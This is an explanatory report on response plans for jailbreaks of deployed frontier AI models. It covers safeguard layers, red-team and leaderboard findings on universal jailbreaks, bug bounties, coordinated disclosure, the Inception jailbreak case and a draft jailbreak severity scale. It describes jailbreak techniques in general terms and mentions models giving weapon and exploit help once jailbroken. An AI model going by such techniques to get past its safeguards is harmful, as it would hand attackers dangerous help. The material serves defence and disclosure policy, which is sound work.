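# Response plans for vulnerabilities found in the safeguards of a deployed frontier AI model

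## Why a deployed model needs a plan for safeguard failures

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. By 2026, such models could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Developers use safeguards, which are measures meant to stop or deter users from getting dangerous help, but people keep finding ways around them. A safeguard vulnerability is a weakness that lets a user get that help anyway. A response plan is the procedure a developer prepares in advance for when a vulnerability is found.

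Software companies have long had response plans for ordinary security holes. Plans for AI safeguards are newer and less settled, but safeguard failures have already had real consequences. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards), according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

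### The layers around a hosted model

Most frontier models are hosted, meaning they run on the developer's own computers and users send them requests through an app or a programming interface (an API). The developer can therefore put checks around the model as well as inside it. A response plan is possible because the developer can also change those checks after release, and can tighten a filter within hours. An open-weight model is different because anyone can download its files and run them without the checks, and the developer cannot recall those files.

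The innermost layer is the model's training. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and they train the model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding the answers that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges that both methods have limits. Much of the biology that helps with vaccines would also help with pathogens, so filtering all of it out would make the model much less useful for medicine. Refusal training changes the model's behavior without removing its capabilities, so the model may still answer a request it would normally refuse if the user rewords it, splits it into steps or sets it in another context.

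Classifiers are smaller AI systems outside the model that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models in July 2026, describes them in unusual detail. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on the sensitive areas of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, determines the answer's threat category and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk. For two of the three models, Sol (the largest) and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. When the pattern looks like the start of a harmful answer, the system pauses its output to the user until a separate check has finished. On a test set that OpenAI made deliberately hard, the combined system caught 94.8% of the high-risk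 biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

Slower checks supplement these. Automated monitoring looks for patterns across conversations that wouldn't be visible in any single message, and an account it flags may get a manual review, stricter blocking or a ban. OpenAI also limits access to its most sensitive cyber and biology help to users it has vetted.

Stacking safeguards works best when they fail independently. If three layers each let through one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets through all three. But attackers look for a trick that beats several layers for the same reason, and multiplying the failure rates then underestimates how many attacks get through. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

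### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot and instructs it never to reveal the ending of a novel. One customer asks for crossword clues about a particular detective story, and the answers include the murderer's name. This is a narrow jailbreak, because it works only for that book and perhaps a few like it. Another customer finds a prompt, such as a request to proofread the shop's catalogue, that gets the chatbot to discuss the ending of any book in the shop. This is a universal jailbreak, which the customer can reuse and share with friends.

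In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe and stresses that it carries a user through harmful processes that take many exchanges with the model. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks for this reason, since an attacker who finds one can reuse it on every turn. A serious cyberattack with an AI model takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and OpenAI argues that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required rises exponentially and the quality of the work drops. In a hypothetical case where each jailbreak works nine times in ten, an attacker would get through a hundred turns in a row about once in 38,000 attempts. A patient attacker would retry the failed turn instead of starting over, but account monitoring should pick up repeated failures.

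A narrow jailbreak can still cause serious harm if the one thing it unlocks is dangerous enough.

### What testers found in the summer of 2026

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak in current models by running the same attacks on models from four developers in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

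The researchers broke jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, drawn mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some blocks place the harmful request inside a story or document, some make a refusal less likely, some encode the text, and some are follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than a hundred million valid ways. The researchers sampled 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses) assembled another 500 attacks by hand. They tested the attacks on 360 dangerous requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To limit costs, they put each attack through a small initial screen and ran only those that passed against the full set of requests. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the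 requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

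More than three quarters of the hand-built attacks against Grok 4.5 were universal, and in the cyber domain alone the cost of finding one fell to $24 (FAR.AI, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they measure how hard the search is, not a market price.

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of these types reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues present this as a minimum, so a model that meets it may still be insecure. Failing it means the model is open to attacks that other developers already block in production using public methods.

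The two rows of zeros don't rule out working jailbreaks. Finding none in 1,000 random draws is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true hit rate of up to about 0.4%, or 400,000 working jailbreaks among a hundred million combinations. The hand-built attacks also found nothing, which suggests that the real rate is far below this upper bound. The automated graders also tended to undercount jailbreaks. When the researchers compared them with human labels on 600 responses, the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just below the threshold. The effect may be small, because strong jailbreaks probably draw fuller answers, which graders miss less often. But it makes the zeros slightly less certain, and the counts for Grok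 and Gemini are, if anything, too low.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in the cyber domain in every round of its testing. The testers often needed only hours to find them. Some kept working through long agentic tasks in which the model looked for software vulnerabilities and developed exploits for them. The jailbroken model seemed to lose none of its skill on public benchmarks of offensive hacking. By the launch on 9 July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

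All of this comes from OpenAI's system card. UK AISI lists no post on the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the number of jailbreaks isn't public and there is no independent account of how well the repairs held. The finding still seems safe to accept, because a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks, while the institute found a new one in every round, because the two teams tried different things under different conditions. FAR.AI sent prepared messages through the ordinary API and scored the text that came back. The institute's testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy. They also saw in real time which classifier had flagged what, so they could adjust each attempt based on the last. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to their target because of the cost. They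 name Boundary Point Jailbreaking as one of the excluded attacks. UK AISI published this automated technique in February 2026 for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. They also left out agent tasks, which produced the institute's most worrying results. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had dealt with the jailbreaks that the institute had reported.

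FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5, but the institute's testers found one in six hours and could not verify OpenAI's final fix, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Someone who tries known attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol will probably fail, while experts who can see its classifier's labels get through in about an afternoon. Real attackers fall somewhere between these two groups. They cannot see the labels, but there are more of them and they have no deadline.

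### Why more vulnerabilities turn up after release

These failures are hard to blame on hurried testing, given how much OpenAI did before launching GPT-5.6. The company spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100-class chip running automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking on, success fell to 10.0%, and after further repairs to zero. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found, but AISI still got past the safeguards. OpenAI itself thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that the realistic aim is to make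 them slow and expensive to find.

Every system that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested can still be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Safeguards have improved, however, and Davies credits engineering effort for this. He reports that over six months, the time AISI's testers needed to bypass them rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. More capable models do not seem to be automatically more resistant, since capability scores explain only about a tenth of the variation in how well models' safeguards hold up (R² = 0.097).

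Several things make safeguards harder to maintain after a model is deployed. New attack techniques appear, and some, like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, automate work that used to need an expert. Old techniques can also keep working. Developers patch the exact prompts that circulate online, which is why Timm and colleagues did not simply copy them, but the underlying mechanism often still works when the prompt is reworded. A new version of a model can also have weaker safeguards than the old one in some areas. The ten biological universal jailbreaks found with expert guidance in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. In OpenAI's tests on severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol answered safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5.

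A developer also can't simply block more requests, because every classifier has false positives. The harmless requests it blocks often come from students, doctors and security staff. OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this gets in the way of legitimate users. It offers them an easy way to retry on a less capable model and intends to reduce the friction. However a developer balances blocking misuse against serving legitimate users, the safeguards will allow some harmful requests.

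### Where the idea of a response plan comes from

Guidance on handling safeguard failures predates the current models. On 27 October 2023, days before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which describes nine practices for frontier developers. Two of them bear directly on safeguard failures. "Reporting Structure for Vulnerabilities" describes a process, modelled on software companies' bug bounties, through which outsiders can report problems, including jailbreaks. "Preventing and Monitoring Model Misuse" suggests that developers watch for misuse, keep reviewing whether their preventive measures work, and prepare for worst-case scenarios. The government stated explicitly that none of these practices were mandatory.

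The institute, then still called the AI Safety Institute, followed in February 2025 with a paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, and a template that turns the paper's advice into concrete questions for a developer to answer. The five principles form a sequence, which the institute set out in a blog post, UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

1. State the safeguard requirements. The developer says what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
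2. Establish a safeguards plan. This is a list of the measures themselves: those that stop a user of the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, those that keep attackers from reaching the system, and "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other two effective over time.
3. Document evidence of sufficiency. Red-teaming results, tests on fixed datasets and automated attacks all count, and third parties should gather or check some of the evidence.
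4. Establish a plan for regular assessment. Safeguards that were good enough at launch may not stay so as new jailbreaks develop, so the developer tests them again and improves them.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient. The developer combines both into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirements now and will go on meeting them, and ideally shows it to outsiders.

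Under principle 4, a developer should have a plan for after deployment. The maintenance safeguards in principle 2 prepare for that plan. Under principle 5, a developer with excellent launch results but no plan for retesting has not met the standard.

Regular assessment tells a developer that its safeguards have failed. It leaves open what happens next, and how fast. For that the developer needs someone with the authority to restrict the model and a sense of which failures justify doing so. It also needs an idea of how long it can tolerate an open hole, which is the hard part of judging whether a plan is sufficient. The 2023 document contributes the channel for outside reports, and the institute's first principle contributes a stated requirement, without which nobody can say that a safeguard has failed. A response plan puts these together and adds a clock. Its stages often overlap in practice,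 since a developer may well restrict something before it knows how serious the problem is:

- Learn that the vulnerability exists.
- Rate how serious it is.
- Contain the risk with quick interim measures.
- Fix the weakness and test the fix.
- Report it to those who need to know.

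## How developers find out about a vulnerability

Attackers may find a safeguard vulnerability before the developer does. The exposure window is the time from when attackers can first use a vulnerability until the developer closes or contains it, so it can open well before the developer learns of the vulnerability and starts its response plan. How quickly the developer finds out depends on four channels: monitoring of its own traffic, continued red teaming after release, bug bounties, and reports from outside researchers.

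### Monitoring live traffic and stored logs

Red-teamers can show that a jailbreak works, but the developer needs monitoring to see whether anyone has used it. Logs record the account, the date and the model's answer, so the developer can work out what an attacker wanted and how much of it they got. Monitoring can also detect misuse that involved no jailbreak.

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published its most detailed account so far of misuse it had found and stopped on its own service. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026) summarises the cases, which date from December 2025 to August 2026. In five, people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In six, they used it to help build software for conventional weapons, including missiles, armed drones and the systems that aim them. Other users ran hotel WiFi scams or built surveillance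 tools for tracking down dissidents. One group had a system that rewrote its malware whenever security software detected it.

Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in the report and used the findings to improve its safeguards. The company could only report operations it had found, so the cases are good evidence that a developer can catch serious misuse this way, but they don't show how much it misses. The cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more advanced Fable and Mythos models came up in only one case, where somebody trained a smaller model on a larger one. Better safeguards may have deterred attackers, but Fable 5 had also been available only since June, with an interruption, so there was less time for misuse to happen or be discovered.

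Monitoring detects failed attacks quickly. A classifier checks a request in seconds, and a burst of blocked requests from one account is a good sign that somebody is probing the safeguards. Successful jailbreaks are harder to detect because a prompt that gets past the classifier doesn't trigger a flag. The developer needs a second check with different weaknesses, such as a slower model that rereads a sample of conversations or an analyst who reads many conversations from a suspicious account.

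Stored logs help most once the developer has learned of the jailbreak some other way. It can then search old conversations for the same pattern and find out who used it and since when. This affects the rest of the response, because a jailbreak that nobody has used is less urgent than one that somebody used last week. The search only goes back as far as the logs do, so a developer that promises customers to delete their data sooner can't search as far back, though the promise may still be the right choice.

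False alarms limit how sensitive the monitoring can be. Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous one but also flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Human reviewers would then get about a thousand false alarms for every real case. The developer can raise the threshold for flagging to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more real cases. An attacker who spreads the work over several accounts makes the problem worse, because no single account looks suspicious enough for a person to review it.

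### Red teaming after release

A red team can find a jailbreak before any attacker does. Because its members know exactly what they typed, they can give the developer a reproducible report, and the developer can start on a fix the same day. Testers may need only hours to find a jailbreak, as the UK AI Security Institute's often did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but months may pass between rounds of testing. If a developer tests once a quarter, a technique that somebody publishes the week after a round may go unnoticed for most of the next three months.

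Much of this work can be retrying old attacks. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University found that a jailbreak technique more than seven months old still worked on many of the leading chatbots of the time, Futurism reported. Retrying known attacks takes little expertise, and a developer can automate the tests and run them whenever it changes the model or a classifier, to catch fixes that have stopped working. Finding new techniques still requires people or expensive automated searches.

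A red team is small, and its members look for problems they know how to recognise. Cybersecurity experts, for example, may overlook a dangerous answer about chemistry. A team with a fixed budget will also stop testing long before a determined criminal does.

Outside testers also depend on the developer to act on their findings, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, and after release for governments and bodies including the EU AI Office. He also has personal contacts at several other developers. Even so, he finds that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set the timetable for a fix themselves, and don't guarantee that they will act on it.

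### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company offers money to outsiders who find weaknesses. This attracts people the company would never have thought to hire, and the company pays only for results.

Anthropic used a bug bounty to test an early version of its jailbreak classifiers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* reports that the company gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude to answer all of them. Anthropic says that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and that nobody got answers to more than five.

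This is reasonable evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but it also shows two limits of a bounty. Under these rules, somebody who got five forbidden answers out of ten would have earned nothing, even though the developer should want to know about that result. The prize was also small for the effort. It comes to less than $5 for each hour that participants spent, and only a winner would have collected it. Today, a prize of the same size would hardly cover FAR.AI's estimated cost of a random search for a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

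Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, they were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. The terms of the two bounties are much alike:

- Researchers must apply, and may take part only if the company accepts them.
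- They must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).
- The company grades each submission against criteria that the researcher cannot see, and decides what counts as a success.
- Anthropic forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without its express consent, including ones it has already fixed.
- OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Neither NDA clearly allows a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Some bounties also run for only a month or two and cover only one product or one kind of attack. Anthropic has since opened an unpaid channel through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing an NDA.

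The NDAs deter some of the people the companies want. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty, most reactions on the forum Hacker News were critical. Users objected that participants would have to stay silent and would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission, and one wrote that the subject was very much in their area but an NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of who stayed away, but Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, makes the same complaint about NDAs in security generally. She asks why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

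A non-disclosure agreement addresses a real danger, since a jailbreak that gets the model to help make a biological weapon could do great harm if it became public before the developer fixed it. That danger justifies keeping the prompts and the model's answers secret, at least until the fix is in place, but it is a poor reason to permanently hide that the vulnerability existed and how long the company took to fix it.

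The British government has taken a more welcoming view of bounties. In 2025, Kate S of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute published a joint blog post on the subject, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They thought that programmes like those OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched could help keep safeguards effective after deployment, much as vulnerability disclosure helps secure ordinary software. They also hoped the programmes would encourage responsible disclosure and draw more security researchers into the field.

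They advised developers to define the scope clearly, so that participants know what success looks like, and to review their own systems and address any weaknesses before inviting outsiders. They also recommended making reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique ID. They warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that a bounty programme alone doesn't make a model safer. A developer that opens a bounty before it has the staff to read the submissions will learn about vulnerabilities late and annoy the people who reported them.

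Kirk and his co-author left open what incentives participants need, how public a programme should be, how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how to handle attacks that work on more than one company's model. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained about most of the same problems.

### How software security handles outside reports

A researcher who doesn't want to join a bounty program, or whose application the company rejects, has to report a jailbreak some other way. Ordinary software has an established procedure for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

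It took a long time to develop. As Aspen Digital recounts, researchers in the early years sometimes published flaws at once, vendors sometimes denied them outright, and the users suffered for it. Vendors often treated the researchers as attackers. In 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened at Carnegie Mellon University to stand between the two sides, and over the following decades the practice turned into international standards, including ISO/IEC 29147 on vulnerability disclosure. A typical case goes like this:

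1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report.
3. Both sides agree on an embargo, usually a few months at most, during which the vendor fixes the flaw. They can still warn other affected companies in private.
4. After the fix, or when the embargo runs out, the researcher or the coordinator publishes the finding.

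The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, because the flaw will become public whether or not a fix is ready. The researcher agrees to wait and eventually gets credit for finding the flaw. Many vendors also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules.

At most AI developers, a jailbreak report doesn't get past the first two steps. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability disclosure programmes they have, which deal with traditional security flaws such as a way into another user's account. Google points people to the feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and could mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but couldn't describe the method that had produced it. The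 thumbs-down button gave no confirmation that anyone had received the report, and the legal form came with a warning that Google might take no action.

SpaceXAI tells people to send vulnerability reports to its safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He got an automated reply and heard nothing more. The company's Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests the following summer, which is consistent with the company ignoring such reports.

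Researchers who look for jailbreaks also cannot be sure of safe harbour. They have to ask the model for prohibited content, which breaks the developer's usage policy. Any promise the developer has made to protect security researchers may not cover this work if its security programme excludes jailbreaks. Careful researchers, whose reports developers most want, have the most reason to worry about this.

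Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers prefer not to know about vulnerabilities. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence. A jailbreak report that the company has acknowledged is such a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, before walking back its support. This shows that liability worries the companies, but not that any of them left a report unanswered for this reason. Having too few staff to handle reports would explain the lack of response just as well.

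Both authors have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has long experience of finding jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models professionally. But their strongest evidence doesn't depend on their opinions, because they quote the companies' own confidentiality terms and anyone can try Google's feedback button themselves.

### The Inception jailbreak

One jailbreak went through the traditional procedure. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, a July 2026 essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Kuszmar (2026) described several weaknesses that had let him get dangerous instructions out of nearly all the major language models. He called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research.

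Kuszmar calls one of these jailbreaks Inception, and its official record begins more than a year before the essay. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, so Anthropic had 50 days' warning and X had 17.

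It is unclear how the companies responded. CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But its vendor list contains a statement only from DeepSeek, which classes the finding as a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from the other six vendors, including Anthropic. Some of them may have fixed the problem without saying so.

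iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a December report on a Greek technology site, reports that Kuszmar and colleagues from CERT had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He disclosed both to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. According to the report, he tried Inception again a few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation, and the same prompts still worked. He says that Anthropic didn't answer his messages about it.

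This rests on Kuszmar's own test, and Anthropic's only account is the word "resolved". The cause may be something other than neglect. Anthropic has replaced its models several times since the spring of 2025, so a fix that worked on one may not have carried over to a later one. The company may also have decided that the jailbreak was too minor to keep working on. CERT/CC rated it low in severity on its own, and the answers Kuszmar obtained with his seven jailbreaks included recipes for Molotov cocktails, which are easy to find elsewhere. They also included advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant, but a few paragraphs of text are a small part of what such a plant requires.

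If the fix failed to carry over, Anthropic could have caught this by replaying the reported prompts before each release. If the company had decided to accept the weakness, "resolved" was the wrong label. Software teams commonly use "won't fix" for flaws they have examined and chosen to leave. With an accurate label, the researcher knows the company's decision and can object. In either case, a short reply would have taken Anthropic very little effort.

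Other reports have gone better. The software developer Willison describes a paper on a way to read the hidden reasoning of several companies' models. The researchers told the companies, all of which acknowledged the report, and afterwards the attack no longer worked. The weakness lay partly in how the services handled stored data, so it was more like an ordinary software bug than most jailbreaks are. Developers can usually fix such bugs completely.

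### How far the software model carries over

The Inception jailbreak worked on eight services with almost the same wording. Software products that use the same library often share flaws too, and CERT/CC exists partly to warn all the affected vendors together. This approach also works well for jailbreaks, as long as the researcher is free to use it. A researcher who submits a jailbreak to one company's bounty program may have agreed not to tell the others, so developers may be slowest to learn about the most dangerous jailbreaks, which work on every service.

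A bigger difference from ordinary software is the lack of a complete fix. A software vendor can often remove a flaw by correcting the faulty line of code, but a blocked jailbreak may still work when reworded. Some weaknesses may be more fundamental. Quanta Magazine describes researchers who got past filters because a filter is typically less capable than the model it guards, and so cannot always understand what the model can.

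Google uses a version of this argument to explain why it doesn't want a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, citing methods that let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about the lasting fix, a disclosure programme would still be useful. A developer that cannot fix a weakness for good can still watch for it, block the most common versions and restrict the accounts that use it, and it needs the report to do any of those things. The meaning of the deadline has to change, though. The two sides could agree on a date by which the known versions fail and the developer has tested some variations, rather than a date by which the flaw is gone.

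Publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed is more dangerous than publishing most software flaws. An attacker who reads about a software flaw often has to write a working exploit and find a computer that still has the flaw, whereas a jailbreak may need only copying and pasting. Publishing a jailbreak after it is fixed may be less dangerous than publishing most software flaws after a patch, provided that the fix also stops reworded versions. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everybody at once, while a software vendor has to wait for its customers to install the update.

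A disclosure deadline is a weaker threat when the flaw is too dangerous to publish. A software researcher can credibly threaten to publish a flaw in 90 days, but a company knows that a responsible researcher won't publish a jailbreak for biological weapons, because doing so would endanger the public far more than the company. Threatening to publish a summary without the prompts is milder but believable, since the summary would embarrass the developer without giving anyone the jailbreak.

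Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to change their NDAs and bounty programs now. The NDAs would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period had passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. Bounties would run all year and cover both cyber and weapons of mass destruction, and developers would publish their criteria for grading submissions.

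For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who the researchers are, receive their reports, notify every affected developer at the same time and set an embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that the developers finance, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. The statistics may be the most useful part, because they would put pressure on slow developers without revealing any prompts and let outsiders see for the first time how quickly response plans work in practice.

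A central clearinghouse that pays for jailbreaks would hold working attacks on every major model, which would make it an attractive target for spies and criminals. It would also have to sort through many weak reports, a burden that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute warned individual developers about.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities directly into CERT/CC's process. A researcher can now reach several developers with one report, without joining a bounty program or knowing anyone at the companies. Developers can still ignore the report. Six of the seven companies on CERT/CC's list for the Inception jailbreak never sent a statement.

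## How the severity of a jailbreak is rated

A developer that invites reports of jailbreaks may receive more than its staff can handle at once. Some will matter far more than others, so a severity rating determines which are handled first. A response plan might send a low-rated jailbreak to the team that retrains the classifiers every few weeks. For a top-rated one, staff might immediately, day or night, call an engineer and an executive with the authority to suspend the model. Attackers can keep using a jailbreak that is rated too low while the report waits in a queue. Rating one too high may cause thousands of legitimate users to lose access over information an attacker could have found in a tutorial.

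It also helps to agree on a scale before anyone needs it. Researchers and developers often disagree about how serious a finding is, and in June 2026 one disputed jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic brought the model back, it published a draft scale so that developers and governments could describe the risk of a jailbreak in the same terms. Its model was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to give each software flaw a number from 0 to 10, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

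### Anthropic's draft scale

Getting past a classifier isn't always dangerous, because developers block some requests that they would rather allow. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Its classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as creating ransomware or other malware and sabotaging power or water systems. They should also block "high-risk dual use" requests, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits, until Anthropic can better limit this help to people it can trust. "Low-risk dual use" covers work like scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use covers debugging and installing patches.

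In practice the classifiers also block much of the low-risk category and some benign requests, because Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide "safety margin" and a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests within this margin gets past the safeguards but gives an attacker little, so an assessor has to look at what the jailbreak unlocks.

The draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from 0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

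Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with one successful jailbreak than with the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and other AI models. The top score is 4, for output that is at the level of a domain expert or speeds experts up considerably, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If the model lists twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only one is real, identifying it takes the expertise that the jailbreak was supposed to replace.

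Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack that a jailbreak technique works on. Measuring it makes the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks a matter of degree. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. A broad technique scores higher because an attacker can use it against many targets and throughout a long attack.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. This axis concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, while one that needs careful prompting and many retries scores low, even if its output would impress a professional.

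Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores 0 if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. Techniques that a red team could find with standard effort fall in between, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

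The wording for discoverability is ambiguous when a jailbreak is confidential but easy to find. If a tester finds one in an afternoon and tells only the developer, its confidentiality suggests a score of 0, but the ease of finding it suggests a high score. Attackers can't copy a technique that stays confidential, but they could still find it themselves. The cautious choice is to base the score on whichever is easier for an attacker, copying the technique or finding it independently.

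The assessor then adds the four scores to get an initial level. Adding them makes sense if each point stands for a multiplication, as on earthquake scales, and Anthropic calls its levels "logarithmic in spirit". A jailbreak with zero capability gain gives attackers nothing new, so it adds no risk however public and easy to use it is, but the other three axes could still give it a high total. Anthropic therefore has the assessor stop scoring and assign CJS-0 if capability gain is zero.

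An assessor may raise the initial level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- A single output is severe enough to demand a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no way of mitigating the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other open findings.

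This rule keeps a developer under commercial pressure from arguing for a lower total once the axes are scored, though anyone doing the scoring can still choose low scores on the axes.

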